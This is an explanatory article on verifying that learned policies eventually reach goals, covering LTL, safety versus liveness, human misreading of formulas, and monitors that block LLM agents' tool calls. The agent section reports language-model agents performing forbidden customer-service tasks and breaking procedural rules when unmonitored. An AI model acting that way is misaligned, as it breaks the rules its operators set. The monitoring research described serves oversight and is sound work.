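# Verifying that a learned policy eventually reaches its goal: what bounded checks can and cannot show

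## What does it mean that a policy will eventually reach its goal?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer's help, to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Researchers have traditionally applied it to computer chips and conventional programs, and in recent years have extended it to policies. A policy is a function, today usually a trained neural network, that takes in observations and chooses an action, such as a steering command for a car or the next move of a warehouse robot. Many requirements on a policy concern harm, such as a robot never hitting a person. Others concern progress, such as a robot arriving at its destination or a request getting an answer. People usually state progress requirements using the word "eventually", which logicians have defined exactly.

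### Policy, environment and run

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) models a policy and its environment in discrete time steps. At each step the environment is in some state x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. The policy receives an observation of x, which may omit part of the state, and returns an action a. A transition relation τ then gives the set τ(x, a) of possible next states. The environment is deterministic if this set always has exactly one member, and non-deterministic if it can have several. The model assigns no probabilities to the possible next states.

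Some policies use only the current observation, while others have a memory, so their actions depend on the sequence of observations so far. A recurrent neural network stores this memory in a hidden state h, a vector of numbers that it updates at every step and takes as an extra input at the next one.

The policy and its environment form a closed loop. The environment's state produces an observation, the observation (with the policy's memory, if it has one) produces an action, and the action leads to a new state. The state of the whole loop is the pair (x, h), where x is the environment's state and h is the policy's memory. A robot can stand on the same spot twice and act differently because its memory has changed, so its position alone doesn't determine what happens next.

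A run is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the closed loop can produce. It starts in a permitted initial state s₀, and each later state is a possible successor of the one before it. A finite run is an initial part of such a sequence.

This picture is much older than neural policies. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) describes a system by a set of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and an initial state. Pnueli noted that this description fits programs that drive robots, and even biological systems, provided that they evolve in discrete steps. The same definitions therefore apply to a system controlled by a neural network, although the network makes the successor relation much harder to reason about.

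A run is treated as an infinite sequence of states, even though every real robot eventually stops. Pnueli's main example was the operating system, a program that is meant to keep answering requests and for which halting is abnormal. A system that does come to rest can be modelled the same way by repeating its last state forever. For learned policies, someone has to choose how to model what follows the end of an episode, because training episodes often end on arrival or when time runs out, and an infinite run needs a next state after that point.

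### The temporal operators

Requirements on runs build on statements that are true or false of a single state, such as "the robot is in the goal region" or "the door is open". Logicians call these atomic propositions. In the setting of Hosseini and colleagues, each one is a linear inequality over the environment's state, so a goal region between 3.5 and 4.5 metres along a track is two of them joined by "and".

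We still have to state when such propositions must hold. Before Pnueli, work on program correctness mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop, which can be specified by relating the input to the final output. Pnueli wanted a notion of correctness that also covered programs that never stop, and singled out two kinds of property. An invariance property holds throughout an execution. An eventuality property guarantees that whenever one situation arises, another will follow sooner or later. An earlier approach used explicit clock variables, which can express any dependence on time. Pnueli thought they were more powerful than the task needed, and instead adapted two operators from tense logic, which philosophers had developed to study statements about the past and future.

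Linear temporal logic (LTL) goes back to that proposal. It is now the most widely used temporal logic in computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*. The standard language adds "next" and "until" to the two operators in Pnueli's 1977 system, "always" and "eventually".

| Operator | Reading | True at step t of a run when |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p holds at the next step | p holds at step t+1 |
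| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | p holds at step t+i for every i ≥ 0 |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | p holds at step t+i for some i ≥ 0 |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | q holds at step t+i for some i ≥ 0, and p holds at every step from t to t+i−1 |

Many papers write ○, □ and ◇ for X, G and F. A formula is true of a run if it is true at step 0.

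In the table, the present counts as part of the future, so a robot that starts at its goal satisfies F goal without moving. Pnueli adopted this convention explicitly, but philosophers usually prefer strict versions in which only later moments count, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The formula p U q also requires q to happen, so a robot that waits forever in front of a door that never opens does not satisfy "waiting U open".

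"Eventually p" (F p) is false exactly when p is false at every step, that is, when "always not p" (G ¬p) is true. To show that a run violates F goal, one therefore has to show that no step of the run reaches the goal.

The operators also nest. G (request → F answer) is true when an answer follows every request, and GF p, "always eventually", is true when p holds infinitely often. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), gives a small example that uses most of these. A robot in an office building must visit each of two offices infinitely often (GF office₁ ∧ GF office₂, where ∧ means "and"), stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy (a G formula), and go to the break room at least once (a plain F formula).

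None of these operators contains a number. Pnueli was aware that users also care whether a response takes ten milliseconds or ten seconds, and left such questions aside. One can put a deadline back with a bounded operator: F[0,k] p is true when p holds at some step no later than step k. This adds no expressive power to the logic, since F[0,3] p is only shorthand for

p ∨ X p ∨ XX p ∨ XXX p

where ∨ is "or". The truth of this formula depends on four states of the run and on nothing after them. F p would need the same disjunction with infinitely many terms.

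### Satisfaction by all runs

So far a formula has been true or false of one run. A closed loop generally has many runs, because there may be many initial states and a non-deterministic environment can respond to the same action in different ways. Hosseini and colleagues use the usual definition, under which a system satisfies a formula if every run from every initial state satisfies it. A single run on which the formula is false is therefore a counterexample that refutes the claim.

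A system can therefore fail to satisfy both a formula and its negation. If some runs reach the goal and others never do, the system satisfies neither "F goal" nor "G ¬goal". So a policy can fail to satisfy "F goal" and still reach the goal nearly every time.

The phrase "every run" is also what separates verification from testing. A tester picks some initial states, lets the policy act for a while, and looks at the outcome. However many trials succeed, they are a sample, and the failing run may start from a state that nobody tried. Manganaris and colleagues describe several methods that differ in just this respect:

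- Model checking, the classical form of verification, explores all possible executions of a model and ends either with a confirmation or with a counterexample.
- Falsification is a directed search for a violating run. Success settles the matter, but a search that comes back empty guarantees nothing.
- Run-time monitoring checks the one run that is under way while the robot acts, so that someone can intervene when an error appears.

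Weaker methods such as falsification are still used because they need fewer assumptions about the network and the environment and work better on realistic robots. Verification needs a mathematical model of the environment, so a proof about "all runs" covers only the runs of that model.

### A corridor with five cells

A small example shows how these definitions work together. A robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and its goal is cell 4. At each step it tries to move one cell left or right. There is a wall at each end, and a robot that moves against a wall stays where it is. The robot observes its cell exactly and has no memory, and the environment is deterministic, so the state of the closed loop is just the cell number.

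Policy A always steps right. Policy B does the same except in cell 3, where it steps back to cell 2. Since there is one initial state and no choice anywhere, each policy has exactly one run:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell under policy A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 for ever |
| Cell under policy B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 and 3 for ever |

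F goal is true if the goal holds at some step. Under policy A, the robot is in cell 4, the goal, at step 4, so F goal is true. Under policy B, the robot alternates between cells 2 and 3 forever after step 1. It never reaches cell 4, so G ¬goal is true and F goal is false.

For F[0,3] goal, only steps 0 to 3 matter. On both runs the robot passes through cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 during those steps, and none of them is the goal, so the formula is false for both policies. Policy A reaches the goal at step 4, so it would satisfy F[0,4] goal. Policy B would not satisfy the formula under any larger bound.

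| Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| F goal | true | false |
| F[0,3] goal | false | false |
| F[0,4] goal | true | false |
| GF (robot in cell 3) | false | true |

The last row is included because it reverses the pattern in the other rows. Policy B brings the robot to the cell next to the goal infinitely often, while policy A does not. A score based on closeness to the goal would keep rewarding B for these visits.

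The two policies differ in one cell out of five. A network trained to imitate policy A that got only that cell wrong would agree with it on 80 per cent of the possible observations but never reach the goal. The two runs are identical through step 3, so any check limited to those steps must return the same result for both policies, even though only one reaches the goal.

With more than one initial state, it matters whether a property holds on all runs or only some. Suppose the robot may start in any of the five cells. Policy A still satisfies F goal and needs at most four steps. Policy B now succeeds only on the run that starts in cell 4 and stays there, and its other four runs never reach the goal. Under Policy B, the system therefore satisfies neither F goal nor G ¬goal, but a tester who tried only cell 4 would report complete success.

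"Eventually p", written F p, is true now if and only if p is true now or F p is true at the next step. On the run of policy B the goal never holds, so this equation requires only that F goal have the same truth value at every step. F goal could then be false throughout, or true throughout even though the robot never reaches the goal. The axioms for LTL that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists exclude the second assignment with a further axiom, which makes "until" (U) the least solution of its equation, the one that is true only where it has to be. The axiom also applies to F p, which is the special case "true U p". Without it, reasoning one step at a time cannot rule out that F goal is true on this run.

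A reader can see that policy B will go back and forth in the corridor forever, but waiting alone would never settle whether it reaches the goal, because "eventually" sets no deadline. Most tools for neural policies examine a fixed number of steps, but people want to check a claim about all steps.

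## How much of an informal requirement does the formula keep?

To check a claim about all steps, someone must first write it as a formula, and everyday sentences about progress can be formalized in many ways. Even in the corridor of five cells, with cell 4 as the target, "the robot should make progress towards its target" could become at least five different formulas, and a policy can satisfy one of them while violating another.

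### Five formulas for one sentence

Let p mean that the robot is in cell 4, and let r mean that someone is calling it there. The candidates are:

- F p: the robot is at the target at least once. This suits a single errand, such as dropping off a parcel.
- GF p: the robot keeps coming back to the target. This suits a patrol, or a robot that has to recharge again and again.
- FG p: from some step on, the robot is at the target and stays there. This suits docking or parking.
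- G(r → F p): a visit follows every call. This suits a robot on demand, which may rest wherever it likes between calls.
- G(¬p → d⁺ < d), where d is the distance to the target now and d⁺ the distance at the next step: whenever the robot is away from the target, its next step brings it closer. This suits someone who wants to see the robot approaching the whole time.

The first two formulas have standard names, which Manganaris and colleagues also use. F p is a guarantee formula, and GF p is a recurrence formula. The distance formula differs because it compares two successive states, while an atomic proposition concerns only one. In the corridor, a finite list of cases such as G(cell 2 → X cell 3) can express the comparison. On a continuous track, the model would have to store the previous distance as part of its state.

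The following runs separate the candidates. The last one takes place on a continuous track, where the robot halves its distance at every step.

| Run | Call | F p | GF p | FG p | G(r → F p) | Distance shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through: 0 1 2 3 4 3 3 3 … | step 0 | true | false | false | true | false |
| Passes through, called later: 0 1 2 3 4 3 3 3 … | step 6 | true | false | false | false | false |
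| Shuttles: 0 1 2 3 4 3 4 3 4 … | step 0 | true | true | false | true | true |
| Backtracks: 0 1 0 1 2 3 4 4 4 … | step 0 | true | true | true | true | false |
| Never moves: 0 0 0 0 … | never | false | false | false | true | false |
| Creeps: distance 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … | step 0 | false | false | false | false | true |

Any two of the five formulas differ in at least one row of the table. The robot that passes through the goal satisfies F p but not GF p, so its behaviour would be enough for a courier but not for a patrol. The shuttling robot satisfies GF p but not FG p, which makes it suitable for patrolling but not for docking. The backtracking robot meets every requirement here except steady approach.

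FG p implies GF p, which in turn implies both F p and the response formula G(r → F p). In the corridor, the distance formula also implies GF p, because a distance of at most four cells can shrink only four times before it reaches zero. This argument fails on a continuous track, as the creeping robot example shows.

The strongest formula available can reject policies that meet the informal requirement. The distance formula rejects any policy that has to go around an obstacle, and FG p rejects every patrol. Researchers also pick weaker substitutes that are easier to check. In one study of navigation policies, which a later section describes, they replaced "progress" with "no in-place loops".

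### When the formula is true and the wish is not met

A robot that has to deliver a parcel needs to stop at the target, or at least slow down. F p is true as soon as one state of the run lies in the target, so a policy that overshoots and drives off satisfies it. Discrete time can also make F p false even though the robot crosses the target. If the target region lies between 3.5 and 4.5 metres and the robot covers two metres per step, it can go from 3 to 5 metres with no state in the region.

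The robot that never moves satisfies the response formula for a different reason. An implication r → F p is false only when r is true and F p is false, so on a run without calls it is true at every step. Logicians say that such a formula holds vacuously. An error in the environment model can cause this. For instance, if nothing ever sets the call variable to true, the proof succeeds for every policy. The policy can also be the cause. If calls register only while the robot is within radio range, a policy that keeps the robot out of range never receives a call and so never violates the formula.

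A third gap lies in the definition of p. In the models that Manganaris and colleagues describe, a labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. Many robots estimate their position by counting wheel turns, and on a wet floor the wheels can slip. If the person writing the labelling function defines p on the estimated position, F p can be true while the robot is still spinning its wheels in cell 2. To fix this, the modeller can include the true position and the estimate as separate variables and define p on the true one. The modeller must then state how far the two can drift apart, and the proof depends on that assumption.

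In *Beyond Spec Conformance*, Klimis uses "validation gap" for the general problem that a system can be formally correct and still not do what the people who asked for it expected.

### How well people read and write these formulas

The five candidate formulas look similar, so it matters whether the people who use them notice the differences. Experiments on this are fairly recent. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) trace the project behind *Little Tricky Logic* to a research talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience, which knew some LTL, noticed it.

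The surveys ran in four rounds over two years. The first round, with 90 students in an applied logic course, showed which questions caused trouble. The later rounds used the most productive questions, first with 57 students, then with 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and finally with 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The formulas were short and concerned a panel with three coloured lights or a toy locomotive. Participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into LTL, and decided whether a given run satisfied a given formula.

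| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas, which anyone specifying a policy has to do, was clearly harder than reading them. The most common writing error was leaving out a G, which turns the response formula into r → F p. This constrains only calls made at step 0, so a robot could ignore every later call and still satisfy it. When reading, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 took "p until q" to be true even if q never happens, which removes the formula's progress requirement. A few people misread "eventually always red" as ruling out any earlier red state that does not last. Under that reading, FG p would reject a robot that touches its target, drifts off and then returns for good.

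The students had no tool for testing what their formulas meant, and such a tool might have caught some of these errors. On the other hand, real requirements are much more complicated than requirements about three lights.

Learned policies are trained on finite episodes, so some researchers use LTLf, a variant that evaluates the same operators on finite runs. F p then requires p to hold at some point in the run, and G p requires p to hold at every step until the run ends. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected more than 3,000 answers on both variants in five surveys. One question was whether GF a and FG a are equivalent in LTLf. They are, although they differ in ordinary LTL, as the shuttling robot shows. On a finite run, GF a requires F a to hold at every state, including the last, where F a holds only if a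 does. FG a requires a to hold from some state through to the end. Both formulas therefore mean that a holds in the final state. If one scores training episodes with LTLf, patrolling and parking become the same requirement, and the shuttling robot passes or fails depending on when the episode stops.

Several respondents carried this finite reading over to infinite runs. When asked for an ordinary LTL formula for "green is on in the final state", six wrote FG green, although an infinite run has no final state and the correct answer was that LTL cannot express the requirement. In another survey, respondents had to write a formula for a green light that stays on for a while, then goes off and remains off. Four confused GF with FG, as shown in the table of runs, and wrote GF ¬green, which allows the light to come back on any number of times.

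Experts made such mistakes too. The 24 respondents recruited through a symposium on finite-run logics in AI got 34 per cent of their written formulas wrong, though some answered during a 15-minute conference slot and may have rushed. Beginners in an embedded systems course got more than 60 per cent wrong.

A person who approves a specification has to read the formula correctly and also foresee everything it permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 people, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. The formulas were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL whose propositions compare real-valued quantities with thresholds and whose operators carry time intervals. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team's movements. Winning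 involved both avoiding red players and making progress, since blue had to reach a flag and bring it home. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win (making it valid), no plan could meet it, or some plans that met it would lose.

On average, participants got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect to score 50 per cent. Participants tended to err towards answering "valid". They did well on valid specifications but were wrong more often than right on those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped after finding one winning plan. If so, they checked whether some run wins instead of whether all runs do. A tester makes the same error by approving policy B in the corridor after a lucky start from cell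 4.

Neither translating the symbols into English nor arranging them as a decision tree made a significant difference to accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 people who had it were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that had claimed temporal logic specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

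A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, a standard teaching method in which learners work on the material themselves. Accuracy was higher than in the earlier study, at 65 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points. But it did not differ significantly between people who had active learning, people who had it with feedback, and people who had neither, so the training doesn't explain the improvement.

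### Translation by language models

If people write the wrong formula this often, it is natural to hand the job to a language model. The main difficulty in measuring how well this works is deciding what counts as a correct translation. Comparing the text of two formulas would be a mistake, since ¬F¬p and G p look different and mean the same thing. The usual test is logical equivalence: two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent if exactly the same runs satisfy both. A model checker can decide this by searching for a run that satisfies

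(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)

and if no such run exists, the formulas are equivalent. Each row of the table of runs above is a solution to this search for some pair of candidates.

An equivalence check still needs a reference formula to compare against. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) used 218 real requirements from medical ventilators, aircraft, nuclear robotics and other fields, with reference formulas that experts had written or vetted. For three of the five collections, they asked domain experts to add every other reasonable interpretation they could think of. One ventilator requirement had 64 plausible formulas that differ in meaning. In an autopilot requirement from Lockheed Martin, the phrase "latch an autopilot pullup" does not specify when the pull-up must start or how long it must last. These are the same choices that separate F p, GF p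 and FG p.

ARTEMIS prompts the language model for a sentence in a restricted form of English, which a fixed procedure then translates into LTL. The writer has to make choices explicit that ordinary English can leave unstated. For example, "upon" triggers the requirement when a condition first becomes true, while "whenever" triggers it every time the condition is true. A separate slot specifies the timing as "immediately", "at next point", "eventually" or "within N ticks".

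Mendoza and colleagues counted a requirement as solved if at least one of ten outputs was equivalent to one of its plausible formulas. By this measure, ARTEMIS solved 1.57 times as many requirements as the best earlier method when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as many when both used GPT-4.1. But on 101 requirements with conditions or time scopes that one earlier tool could not handle at all, ARTEMIS solved only 61 per cent with Gemini and 27 per cent with GPT-4.1. In a further test, Gemini produced up to 1,000 candidates for each requirement, and for 14 per cent of the requirements none was plausible.

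Both models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so these percentages probably understate what is possible now. The benchmarks are also small. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses only 15 requirements, each with a formula that people wrote beforehand. A better model would make fewer plain errors, but only the person who wrote the ventilator requirement can say which of its 64 readings was meant. The scoring rule also doesn't count the work of finding the right formula when a user receives ten and one is right.

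### What a proof leaves open, and what people can check

A proof that a closed loop satisfies a formula relates a model to that formula, but it doesn't show that the formula matches the informal requirement. If we write the requirement as a second formula and prove the two equivalent, the same doubt applies to the second formula. At some point a person has to compare a formula with an unwritten intention. Greenman and colleagues noted in their 2022 study that verification tools offer no protection against a formula that misstates the intention, since they check whatever property the user wrote.

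Tools can detect some mistakes automatically. A vacuity check looks for parts of a formula that made no difference to the result. For G(r → F p), the tool replaces F p with "false" and checks again. The resulting formula is equivalent to G ¬r, which is true only if no run contains a call. If the closed loop satisfies that as well, the original proof had nothing to do with the robot's answers, and the author should check the model or the policy. If it doesn't, the model checker returns a run in which a call occurs, and the author can inspect how the robot responds. In their paper on finite and infinite runs, Greenman and colleagues cite such checkers among the tools meant to make temporal logic easier to use, and point out that the designers of these tools did not study what people misunderstand.

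Vacuity checks do not catch the robot that passes through its target, because it does reach the target and so satisfies F p non-vacuously. In that case it helps to check a closely related, stronger formula, such as FG p. If the closed loop satisfies F p but violates FG p, the counterexample is a run on which the robot fails to stay at the target, and whoever wrote the requirement can decide whether that matters.

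Recent tools turn this into a systematic procedure. They collect many candidate formulas, compute runs on which the candidates disagree, and ask the author to accept or reject each run. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, give the example of a service robot that picks up objects and delivers them. The obvious formula is G(pickup → F deliver). Their simulated user rejects a run in which the robot picks up an object, picks up another and then makes one delivery. The obvious formula accepts this run, because a single delivery comes after both pickups and so answers both. The user also rejects a run in which pickup and delivery happen in the same step, which F allows because the present counts as part of the future. After 16 labelled runs, the procedure arrives at

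G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

which requires a later delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup before it. Across 36 target formulas, the procedure found every one when it compared all remaining candidates, and needed fewer than seven labelled runs on average beyond an initial ten.

The author may need to answer only a few questions even when there are many candidates, because a well-chosen run rules out about half of them whichever answer the author gives. In the experiments of Mendoza and colleagues, no requirement needed more than 11 runs, while an earlier tool that compared candidates two at a time needed up to 93. But in both papers, a program stood in for the author and answered every question correctly.

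Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested the approach on fifty crowdworkers in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. The crowdworkers, who were not required to know LTL, read three English requirements about coloured lights and judged example runs, each ending in a part that repeats for ever. The tool used their answers to eliminate candidate formulas. These candidates were the correct and incorrect formulas that LTL-trained people had written in the two studies by Greenman and colleagues. The crowdworkers ended up with the correct formula in 56 per cent of cases, while the trained people had written a correct one in 43 and 44 per cent of cases in the two studies.

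The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers, because the right formula was always on their list, while the trained people had to write it themselves. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant for the response requirement, under which every step with a red light needs a blue light at that step or later. Of the outcomes, 44 per cent were still wrong, even though the sentences were far simpler than most real requirements. The tool can at least end without a formula when the answers rule out every candidate, so the author learns that either the list or the sentence needs work.

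Example runs also don't solve the sensor problem. The author sees a sequence of labels, such as "at target" or "not at target", and judges whether that sequence is acceptable. If the labelling function computes "at target" from a position estimate that drifts, the author can judge every sequence correctly and still approve a formula about the robot's estimated position rather than its true one. Finding that error requires measurements on the real robot, such as comparing its estimated and true positions at many places along the corridor.

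## Why can no finite run show that a policy never arrives?

Suppose the requirement is F p, where p holds exactly when the robot is at its target, and the robot does not arrive during an hour-long run of the policy. That hour does not refute F p, and neither would a hundred more, because F p is a liveness property, a kind of requirement that no finite observation can refute by itself. Lamport described liveness and its counterpart, safety, informally in 1977, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) added a formal definition of liveness to the existing one for safety.

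### Safety and liveness

In Lamport's informal version, a safety property means that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property means that some "good thing" eventually does. For the exact version, take a property P to be a set of infinite sequences of states, namely those that meet the requirement. Write αβ for a finite sequence α followed by an infinite sequence β. Then:

- P is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside P has a finite initial part α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
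- P is a liveness property if for every finite sequence α there is some β such that αβ is in P.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable step, and nothing later can undo it. Any finite sequence of steps, however, can still be extended to satisfy a liveness property, such as eventually reaching the goal.

The proof that F p is a liveness property takes two lines:

Let α be any finite sequence, and let β be an infinite sequence whose first state satisfies p. Then p holds at some step of αβ, so αβ satisfies F p.

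This argument requires only that some state satisfies p. The policy doesn't have to be able to produce the sequence β. For example, after policy B has moved through cells 0 1 2 3 2 3 in the corridor, the definition still allows the continuation 4 4 4 …, although B always steps back from cell 3. The result is about the formula alone, so it holds for every policy.

The bounded formula F[0,k] p is a safety property. If a sequence violates it, p is false at every step from 0 to k, and those k+1 states prove the violation regardless of what follows, however large k is. A later section discusses the advantages and disadvantages of adding a deadline.

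Of the five formulas for "progress towards the target" in the previous section, F p, GF p, FG p and G(r → F p) are all liveness properties. After any finite run, the robot could still satisfy all four by going to the target and staying there. The distance formula is a safety property, because a single step that fails to bring the robot closer violates it permanently. It is therefore the only one of the five that can be refuted from a log of a bad run.

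### Every requirement splits in two

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties but combine the two. Alpern and Schneider's example is "p until q". Its safety part is that p does not fail before q happens, and its liveness part is that q eventually happens (F q). A robot that must wait until a door opens violates the safety part if it walks off while the door is closed, and a log shows the step at which it did so. If the robot waits forever in front of a closed door, it violates only the liveness part, and no finite log can show that.

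Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They used topology, but the argument also works with finite sequences alone. Given a property P, let S contain each infinite sequence whose finite initial parts can all be extended to members of P. S is a safety property because any sequence outside it has a finite initial part that cannot be extended to a member of P. Let the liveness property L contain every sequence that is in P or outside S. The sequences in both S and L are then exactly those in P.

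It remains to check that L is a liveness property, so take any finite sequence α. If some continuation of α is in P, that continuation is also in L. If none is, then every continuation of α lies outside S and hence in L. Either way α can be extended into L. (For "p until q" this recipe gives a slightly weaker liveness part than F q. It also admits sequences that have broken the safety part and never reach q, but the intersection is the same.)

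A finite run can refute P only by refuting its safety part, S. If a finite run refutes P, no continuation of it is in P, so it refutes S as well. For F p, every finite sequence can be extended to one that satisfies F p, so S contains all sequences and no finite run can refute F p.

### What a monitor can report

At any time, a run-time monitor has observed only a finite part of a run. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011) argued that two verdicts are therefore too few, and defined three. The verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation of the observed part satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "not yet known" otherwise. A verdict of true or false is final, so the monitor can stop.

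| Formula | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| F p | yes, once p holds | no |
| G p | no | yes, once p fails |
| F[0,k] p | yes, once p holds by step k | yes, once step k has passed without p |
| p U q | yes, once q holds, if p held until then | yes, once p fails before q has held |
| GF p | no | no |
| FG p | no | no |
| G(r → F p) | no | no |

The monitor can never give a final verdict on GF p, because after any finite run p may still hold infinitely often or never again. Bauer and colleagues call a finite run "ugly" if no further observation could lead to a verdict, and for GF p even the empty run is ugly. Following Pnueli and Zaks, they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly finite runs. All safety properties are monitorable, and so is every property that, like F p, is always confirmed after finitely many steps if it is true. The lecture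 notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) add that some other LTL formulas are monitorable too, but not all.

The term "monitorable" can mislead. F p counts as monitorable because confirmation always remains possible, but its monitor will never report a failure, so an operator cannot use it as a failure alarm.

Formulas that a monitor can never confirm or refute are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a public collection of specifications for real systems. For 43 of them (44 in a later passage of the same paper), the monitor had a single state and could only report "not yet known".

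### What a time-out shows

People who evaluate a learned policy usually stop each episode after some number of steps k and count an episode without arrival as a failure. A time-out refutes F[0,k] goal (arrival within k steps) on that run, but the verdict on F goal (eventual arrival) is still "not yet known". In the corridor, policy B times out under every limit, but each time-out shows only that B did not arrive within that limit.

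Suppose a policy arrives in 90 of 100 episodes with a limit of 500 steps. Each of the 90 arrivals confirms F goal on its run, and raising the limit would not change that. In some of the other ten episodes, the robot may have been one step from the goal, and in others it may have been going in circles. Raising the limit can turn some of these time-outs into arrivals, but however high the limit, a time-out does not prove that the robot would never arrive. Estimating the probability of arrival from many sampled episodes requires assumptions about chance, which a later section discusses.

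Two modelling choices can hide the difference between a policy that arrives late and one that never arrives. One is to score episodes in LTLf, the finite-run variant of LTL, in which F goal is false if the episode ends before the robot arrives. The other is to treat the last state of an episode as repeating forever, which makes G ¬goal true after every time-out. Both are reasonable if nothing more could have happened, for instance because the battery lasts exactly 500 steps, but then the battery belongs in the environment model. If the experimenter chose to stop at step 500, the verdict that the robot never arrives is a result of that choice.

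### Monitors for language-model agents

A language-model agent is also a policy, since it maps a conversation to a tool call, such as issuing a refund or sending an email. Writing down a transition relation for the customer is hard, so several groups have built monitors that check the agent's calls against temporal formulas. These monitors treat "eventually" in different ways.

ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), accepts the widest range of formulas, LTLf with X, F, G and U over facts about tool calls. (The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also uses LTLf for finite plans.) A contract might require a confirmation after every refund, G(refund → F confirm). If a refund has not been confirmed, the monitor keeps the contract open, because the confirmation may still come. It reminds the agent of the contract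 when the session is about to end, and reports a failure only if the session closes without a confirmation. This is reasonable for customer service, where sessions end. A developer who can't wait that long can instead write G(refund → X confirm), a safety property that the monitor enforces by rejecting any next action other than the confirmation.

On SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked from 32 to 98 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The share of permitted tasks that the agent completed fell only slightly, from 91 to 90 per cent. Putting the rules in the prompt blocked 94 per cent of the forbidden tasks but cut completion to 64 per cent. Using a second language model as a judge blocked 98 per cent but cut completion to 24 per cent.

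Xiao and colleagues also replayed 4,464 recorded sessions from another benchmark, τ²-bench. Claude 3.7, now an old model, got the right final result in all four attempts on 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the domain. No task had four attempts that all got the right result without breaking a rule. Much of this was due to one rule, which forbids sending text to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four correct attempts and no violations rose from zero to 59, 26 and 19 per cent in the three domains. These scores don't measure how often an agent left a follow-up obligation open, so they are weak evidence about "eventually" requirements.

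*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) uses the symbol F, but usually to mean something weaker than "eventually". Its policy language has seven forms, all intended to be safety properties. The form "a -> F b" means that b must follow a before a happens again. An agent that drafts one email, never has it reviewed and never drafts another does not violate "draft -> F review". The rule resembles the formula for pickups and deliveries that Roy and Huang's procedure arrived at, but without the requirement that the delivery ever takes place. All 15 policies that Xavier and colleagues wrote fit the seven forms, but this is limited evidence that these forms are enough in practice, because they chose the policies partly to use every form.

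*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals mostly with rules about sequence, such as authenticating a customer before opening an order. Its specifications use the predicates Before, After, Forall and Exists, and the sequence of calls must satisfy them at every step. The system checks each proposed call before it takes effect and makes the model generate another if the call would break a rule. In tests on retail and airline tasks, the share of behaviour that followed the rules rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. An agent that makes no calls never breaks a rule about sequence, so task completion matters too. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. *ProbGuard* (2025), which estimates the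 risk of a future violation from a model learned on past runs, could handle a wider range of formulas but also concentrates on conditions that must always hold.

The technical reason for this preference is that a monitor that can block actions can enforce safety properties, as Ferrando (2026) proves by induction in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*. If the sequence of completed actions is acceptable so far, and the monitor releases each new action only when the longer sequence is also acceptable, then the sequence always stays acceptable. The proof requires every initial part of an acceptable sequence to be acceptable too. "The robot has arrived" does not meet this requirement, because the robot has not yet arrived in the early part of a successful run. A monitor that blocked every run in which the robot had not yet arrived would block the first step. Ferrando also warns that if a monitor detects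 only irreparable violations, the absence of a report does not mean that the property is satisfied.

### What a model of the system adds
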